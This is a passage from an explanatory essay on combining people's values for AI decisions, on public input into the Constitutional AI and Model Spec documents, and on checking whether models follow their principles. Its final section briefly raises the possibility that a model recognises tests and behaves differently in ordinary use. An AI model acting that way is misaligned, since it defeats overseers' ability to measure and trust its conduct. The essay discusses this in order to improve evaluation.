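A group may accept losing one vote more easily than losing every vote. This matters for AI because a system can apply the same weights to thousands of decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging people's weights, as the voting-based system does, affects a minority.

The weights each person gives to different values can be represented as an arrow. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, the share of pairs that two people rank differently is proportional to the angle between their arrows, from none when the arrows point the same way to all when they point in opposite directions. Averaging everyone's weights decides less than a proportional share of disputed cases in a minority's favor. The shortfall grows with the angle between the minority and the majority, because opposing weights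 cancel out and leave mostly the majority's.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose averaging the angles instead. Their *angular mean* is the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. The table compares the two methods when an 80% majority share one set of views and a 20% minority share another.

| Angle between the groups | Method | Disputes the minority wins | All comparisons that match the minority's view |
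|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Ordinary average | 16% | 58% |
| 90° | Angular mean | 20% | 60% |
| 170° | Ordinary average | 2% | 7% |
| 170° | Angular mean | 20% | 24% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that, when options are evenly spread, the angular mean's rankings will in the long run agree with each group on a share of comparisons at least as large as the group's share of the population. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this for every batch of options the system ranks, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

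This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it includes comparisons that nobody disputes. At an angle of 90°, even the ordinary average meets it easily, at 58%, though the minority wins less than its share of disputes. The guarantee also counts every comparison equally, so a group could get its share in minor cases and lose the ones it cares about most.

The researchers tested several rules on three real datasets, including the Moral Machine and the Pittsburgh food donations. People's weights were similar enough that every rule met the standard. The rules differed clearly only when the researchers selected participants who disagreed more. The angular mean then did much better than the ordinary average, but a voting rule that could adjust its rankings from batch to batch did even better. Such a rule is harder to explain to the people it affects, because no single set of weights describes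 what it does.

People may also misreport their weights. Feffer and colleagues find that a majority can exaggerate enough to cancel out whatever the minority reports. Once neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Picking a person at random for each decision and following that person's view would remove the incentive to lie. A 20% minority would then win about 20% of disputes. But many people would object to a car that chose at random whose morality to apply, and two identical accidents could end differently.

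### Several agreements or several answers

In the taxi example, nobody favours a weight of 0.55. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single consensus may represent no one when people fall into distinct camps. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets people form several agreements. Each person has a software agent with a limit on how far it will move from that person's values. Agents connect with others whose values are close enough and repeatedly adjust towards them, while being pulled back towards their own starting point. A connection breaks when two agents' values are too far apart. Each group that remains connected reaches its own agreement.

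The researchers tried this on the values of 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The most permissive limits produced one group, and stricter ones produced 3, 8 and 45. With eight groups, supplying sustainable energy to the rest of the Netherlands was the favourite policy of one group and the least favourite of another.

People's values were closer to their own group's agreement than to the single consensus from Lera-Leri's method. That result was likely, because dividing people into smaller, more similar groups usually brings them closer to their group's view, and someone alone in a group matches it perfectly. With the strictest limits on compromise, the grouping method produced one large group and many people on their own. The researchers set those limits themselves, based on the distances between participants, so we don't know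 how far people would really have compromised.

Separate agreements work best when groups can live by separate decisions. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different parts of the municipality, which would help only if people who agree live near each other. Language models are less constrained in how they can accommodate disagreement. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a perspective, and models whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. If 70% of people would answer yes to a question, a model of the last kind would answer yes about 70% of the time.

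A constitution that records dissent also avoids a false consensus. But someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, and a range of answers doesn't help a self-driving car that is about to crash, because it has to take one action.

### Choosing a rule is a moral choice

We can use mathematics to work out what each rule implies, but not to choose between the rules. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) proves that one form of utilitarianism and one form of egalitarianism share four basic conditions, including that everyone counts equally, and differ only in a further condition about consistency. Someone who accepts the four shared conditions still has to decide whether a large benefit to many people can outweigh a serious loss to one person. Voting on the rule would not avoid this decision, because a vote also needs a rule for combining people's choices. The fair procedures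 that political philosophers propose also depend on moral premises.

Several facts could still help people choose a method. Two are how much each person stands to gain or lose, as in the Pell Grant example, and whether the same people keep losing. The case for special protection is weaker if minorities change from one decision to the next than if one group loses for years. Two others are how easily people can misreport and whether they must share one decision at all. *Finding our common moral values* similarly treats the choice of method as dependent on the problem.

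Researchers can also ask people what they think of the rules. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) finds that people consider it more intuitive to multiply everyone's gains, as Levine and colleagues suggest, than to add them. The two rules gave different answers in only 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one collection of moral dilemmas, so the choice between them may often make no difference. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) suggests that people's dislike of inequality is unrelated to their politics. This gives some hope that political opponents could agree on a rule, although people within each party may still differ widely.

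It also helps to know whether the losers accept a decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 online workers, who all saw decisions on workplace policies that went against their stated views. Some could first explore a display of other participants' opinions and hear recordings of their experiences. They trusted the decisions more, and considered them more legitimate, than did participants who had not seen the display. This suggests that acceptance depends partly on how people learn about those who disagree with them. But the decisions had no real consequences for the participants, and people can accept an unfair rule if someone presents it well.

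A designer can also check whether the choice of rule matters in a particular case. The three rules gave the taxi safety weights of 0.2, 0.34 and 0.55. If it would drive the same way at all three, the passengers don't need to resolve their disagreement. If it would drive faster at 0.2, whoever chooses that rule should be able to justify it to the passenger who asked for 0.9.

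## Does public input change how language models behave?

The taxi's passengers can ask whoever set its safety weight to justify the choice. People who use a language model are in a weaker position, because its developer has made many such choices before they type anything. Some developers now write these choices down as principles, and Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public what the principles should be.

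Supporters think that public input on a model's written principles lets ordinary people shape the model. Anyone can read a written principle, object to it and suggest a better one, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers in a reward model. Critics object that the company still chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to use. They also object that a model may not follow its principles, whoever wrote them. Public input affects behaviour only if it changes the principles and the principles then change what the model does, and each step needs separate evidence.

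### How developers train a model on written principles

Researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, the best-known method, in 2022. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises its two stages.

Suppose a user asks for an insult to send to a neighbour. In the first stage, the model writes an insult, criticises it using a principle such as being respectful, and rewrites it, perhaps as a firm but polite complaint. Developers then train the model on many such rewritten answers so that it produces similar ones directly.

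In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt. A language model then picks one by following an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The rest works like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that the reward comes from the language model's choices. Developers can therefore change the standard by editing a sentence, whereas ordinary RLHF would require people to compare thousands of answers again.

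The drawback is that the public's words reach the model only through another model's interpretation of them. The phrase "most respectful", for example, leaves open whether a blunt answer is disrespectful. People who vote for a principle therefore leave much of its meaning to whatever system applies it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases that lawmakers did not foresee.

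### A constitution from a thousand Americans

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults and told them that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced repetition and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

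Turning these into a constitution involved many choices, and the researchers made all of them.

| Step | What the researchers chose | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit people | A sample matching the population by age, gender, income and region, limited to people who had read about and discussed generative AI | It leaves out people who know little about AI but may still be affected by it, and may not match the population by race |
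| Start the discussion | 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution | Early participants see the researchers' ideas first |
| Moderate | To remove or rewrite unsuitable statements, leaving 275 | Some demands disappear, such as that AI should report illegal activity, which this kind of training cannot achieve |
| Rank the statements | Agreement across groups with different opinions | Statements that one group dislikes rank lower, even if most people support them |
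| Set a cut-off | 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution | A longer list would have included more disputed ideas |
| Merge | To combine similar statements by hand and give each result equal weight | The constitution no longer reflects how many people proposed an idea or how much they cared about it |
| Reword | To turn each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers | Absolute rules become matters of degree |
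| Resolve conflicts | To leave this to the model | Participants have no say in which principle wins |

The ranking protects minorities better than a simple count of votes would. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants. A statement supported by 98% of that group and 70% of the smaller one has about 92% support overall, but it scores 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution, even though the first is more popular overall.

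Participants agreed on a lot, with the median statement scoring 0.70, and Huang and colleagues conclude that public input might help bridge political divisions. But people agree more easily on general statements than on how to apply them. The researchers acknowledge that two people can both want an unbiased chatbot and still disagree about whether a particular answer is biased.

At least four of the researchers' example statements appear almost word for word in the final constitution, including one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Three of the four came from Anthropic's principles. The researchers also think their examples made little difference, since participants saw so many other statements. Participants voted on the examples too, so they probably did support them. But the researchers found that about half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and some of that overlap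 began with their own examples.

Rewording changed the meaning of some statements. "The AI should not lie" is a prohibition, but an instruction to choose the more truthful of two answers would favour a small lie over a large one. People who refuse to trade honesty for anything else might not recognise this as their principle.

### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping the data, prompts and training settings the same. They then compared the two.

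| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, judged by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, judged by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The two scores from people are Elo ratings, which chess players also use and which work much like Bradley–Terry scores. (The published table labels the second one "harmfulness", but the accompanying text treats a higher score as better.)

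Huang and colleagues describe the public model as less biased than the standard model and equivalent on the other tests, but there are two exceptions. People rated the standard model as slightly more harmless. This difference was only just statistically significant, and the gap of 22 points means that people would prefer the standard model's answer about 53% of the time. The public model also scored lower on a test of how closely a model's answers match those of different political groups in American opinion surveys. Its scores were two to three percentage points lower for every group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

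The nine dimensions of bias include age, disability, religion and race. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits a principle in the public constitution about being understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. But the questions in the bias test don't include enough information to answer them, so a model can do well by declining to guess. The public model declines to give opinions more often, which might explain part of its lower bias score. Testing both models on similar questions that did contain the answer would show whether the public model was less biased or just more likely to decline.

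The public model was sometimes more willing to answer than the standard model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on facts and objectivity. However, the researchers chose such questions because they expected the models to differ, so the examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

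Because the constitution was the only thing the researchers changed on purpose, the experiment is good evidence that the text affects the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence about the value of involving the public, because an expert who cared about disability and objectivity might have written a constitution with similar effects. The researchers also trained only one model on each text, so some small differences between the models could be due to chance. A stronger study would compare several public constitutions with several written by experts, and train more than one model on each.

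### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

OpenAI asked the public about the Model Spec, a document it was already using to describe how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers and explained their choices, much as participants did for CoVal. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

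The researchers gave the Spec to a language model and asked it to rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants, who did not read the Spec, agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may not measure support for the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The model might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Spec. Running it with and without the Spec would have shown how much the Spec contributed.

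The researchers then tried two ways of finding changes that would reduce the disagreements. In the first, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs that a user was suicidal, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

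OpenAI's staff decided what to do with the proposals.

| Decision | Example | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Clearer wording about which political discussion the Spec allows | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Deferred | Allowing erotica for consenting adults | It needed more research and product development |
| Refused | Allowing more political content tailored to particular people | It could help someone target large numbers of people individually |

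The refusal shows why a company might not simply follow a survey. Someone ranking answers to a single political question has little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages. But participants could have considered this if OpenAI had explained it and asked them again. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them, and it accepts that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also says public input is less likely to change the rules with the most authority, which users and developers cannot override.

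### Who writes the current documents

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what OpenAI and the developer allow.

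According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders have no vote, but they can send feedback or criticise the document publicly, and OpenAI says that many changes have come from such feedback.

Some of the decisions are moral. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new version, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The example of the runner who turns off her alarm raised the same problem. OpenAI wants the model to help people reflect and then let them choose,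 which is reasonable, though other people might reject it.

Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI has removed or played down the instructions to love humanity and be curious while describing the cuts as "style guidance". A reader may consider these instructions values rather than style. Mowshowitz can compare the versions and make this criticism because the document is public, which supports part of the argument for written principles, but only OpenAI can act on the criticism.

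Anthropic's document, Claude's constitution, has changed more. According to Beltoft and colleagues, the 2023 version consisted of short rules that drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules from DeepMind. The current version, from 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, but relies mostly on broad values and gives reasons for each. It ranks being safe above being ethical because of continuing uncertainty. Its primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, who drew on the knowledge of AI researchers with experience of working with Claude. Beltoft and colleagues mention no public vote on either version.

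Critics argue that the constitution has lost legitimacy because Anthropic now justifies it with its own reasoning instead of recognised outside sources. This argument is more convincing when the source is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights than when it is Apple's terms of service, which the public didn't choose either. A document that gives reasons is also easier to argue with than a list of borrowed rules, but being able to argue with it doesn't give the public power over what Anthropic decides.

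Interviews inside the industry suggest why companies rarely give the public decision-making power. Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people working in commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023 for *Going public* (2023). The interviewees thought that public participation could make AI more beneficial to society. In practice, it was expensive, depended on scattered individuals or teams, and raised concerns about exploiting participants. Companies had no incentive to be open about it. It was also hard to decide whom to involve when a system had no clear context of use, which is a particular problem for general-purpose chatbots. Groves and colleagues conclude that participants had no decision-making power and that their input had little lasting effect on the labs.

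Many interviewees came from the researchers' own networks or were recruited for their interest in participatory or responsible AI. Such people might be expected to describe participation favourably, which makes the negative conclusion more credible. With only 12 interviews, that conclusion may still not apply to every lab.

Since then, Anthropic's researchers have trained a model on principles chosen by public vote, and OpenAI has changed a document it uses in practice and published the data from its survey. Both exercises were larger and more open than we would have expected from the interviews. But Anthropic's model was experimental, and OpenAI's staff could reject any proposal, so OpenAI's survey is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

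### Constitutions that keep a record of disagreement

Beltoft and colleagues want the public to have a continuing role. Their proposal is for a national language model, with Denmark as the example, and would let citizens suggest and challenge provisions for as long as the model is in use. A committee with real authority would make the decisions and mark each provision in one of three ways:

- *Settled* means that nobody has a serious remaining objection. Most provisions should be settled, including those based on human rights.
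- *Contested* means that informed people still disagree. The constitution keeps the minority's version beside the main one and records who supported each and why.
- *Underdetermined* means that the constitution deliberately leaves the question open, for instance because the model will operate in countries with conflicting laws.

The committee would treat a provision as contested only if the disagreement was about values, survived informed discussion and came from an identifiable group. Developers could then let the model present both views, use the main version except in settings where the other fits better, or hand the decision to a person. Keeping the losing versions would also let anyone check whether the same group kept losing.

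This would have preserved some of what the Polis exercise left out, because a statement that one group strongly opposed could have entered the constitution as contested. The committee would still leave out views that were not common in any identifiable group, which may include that of a CoVal participant who wanted chatbots to take a side when the evidence was overwhelming.

To find out whether hostile citizens could take over such a process, the researchers simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 25 developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens. Some citizens were "bad actors" who proposed harmful provisions, flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, or were split between the two strategies. The researchers counted a constitution as sound if at least 90% of its provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs produced a sound constitution as long as bad actors made up no more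 than 55% of citizens when they proposed harmful provisions, or 80% when they made false claims.

The developers explain much of this result. The simulation assumes that they are all honest, that honest members vote for a harmful provision 15% of the time, and that bad actors on the committee do so 95% of the time. If half the citizens are bad actors, a typical committee has 37.5 honest members and 12.5 bad ones, so a harmful provision receives on average

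37.5 × 0.15 + 12.5 × 0.95 = 17.5 votes

and fails, because it needs 25. If citizens held all 50 seats, it would receive 25 × 0.15 + 25 × 0.95 = 27.5 votes and pass. The researchers' own results have the same pattern. When at least three quarters of citizens were bad actors, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% with developers in 75% of the seats and 0% with developers in 25%.

The simulation assumes that developers have good intentions, so it cannot resolve critics' concerns about the developers themselves. It also gives every provision a hidden label, harmful or harmless, so that a vote can be right or wrong, but people disagree about whether many contested provisions are harmful. Even when every citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and 23% of harmless proposals had not entered the constitution. A real committee would need enough time and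 staff to keep up.

### From the text to the model's conduct

Even a constitution that everyone had approved would affect users only through training. OpenAI says its models depart from the Spec because the document may be newer than the latest model, training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and no training can cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers during training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The company accepts that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

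To measure the gap, OpenAI released a set of tests called Model Spec Evals in March 2026. The tests cover as many of the Model Spec's requirements as possible, with a few scenarios for each. Newer models complied more often than older ones, and the company thinks most of the improvement is genuine. A small part arises because older models were judged by rules written after their training. OpenAI had earlier reported a similar improvement on a different set of test questions, also partly because of policy changes.

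These tests are useful for finding failures, since one clear violation proves that a model does not always comply. Passing results are harder to interpret. A company that writes the rules, trains the model and writes the tests may have the same blind spots at every step, and a few examples cannot cover all the situations in which a requirement such as honesty applies.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their models followed their constitutions. In one informal check, they showed both models a principle from the public constitution about giving information only with high confidence. The public model's answer agreed with the principle, while the standard model's answer was that it did not make value judgements or have principles in that sense. Agreement doesn't show that a model follows the principle, since its next answer can still contain an invented date.

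When a model does behave well, there are at least four possible explanations:

1. It has learned the principle in a form that will guide it in new situations.
2. It has learned something narrower that usually gives the same answers.
3. It has picked up signs that it is being tested and would behave differently in ordinary use.
4. It would have behaved this way without the constitution, because of its other training.

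The public model's behaviour on politics illustrates the second possibility. A model might decline to say which party is better because it has learned to be objective, or because it has only learned to avoid politics. Asking whether unemployment fell under a particular president would help to distinguish the two, because only an objective model would give the figures. Observers who infer rewards from behaviour face the same difficulty.

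Tests therefore need cases where plausible explanations predict different answers. Mowshowitz criticises the new Spec on similar grounds, because in many of its examples several considerations support the same answer. If honesty, kindness and the user's wishes all favour one reply, that reply doesn't show which of them the model would follow when they conflict.

Harder questions do not help check the third explanation if the model can still recognise a test. Evaluators can instead make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use. OpenAI instructs its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, but models may also recognise a test of whether they follow this instruction. To check the fourth explanation, evaluators can train otherwise identical models with and without a particular principle,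 much as Huang and colleagues did with whole constitutions.

None of these checks would show whether the model does what the public meant. Huang and colleagues hired separate raters to compare the two models and did not include the people who had voted on Polis. The voters could have read pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them and picked the one closer to what they meant. If they had preferred the standard model, the researchers would have had reason to recheck their own edits and how the language model had interpreted the principles.
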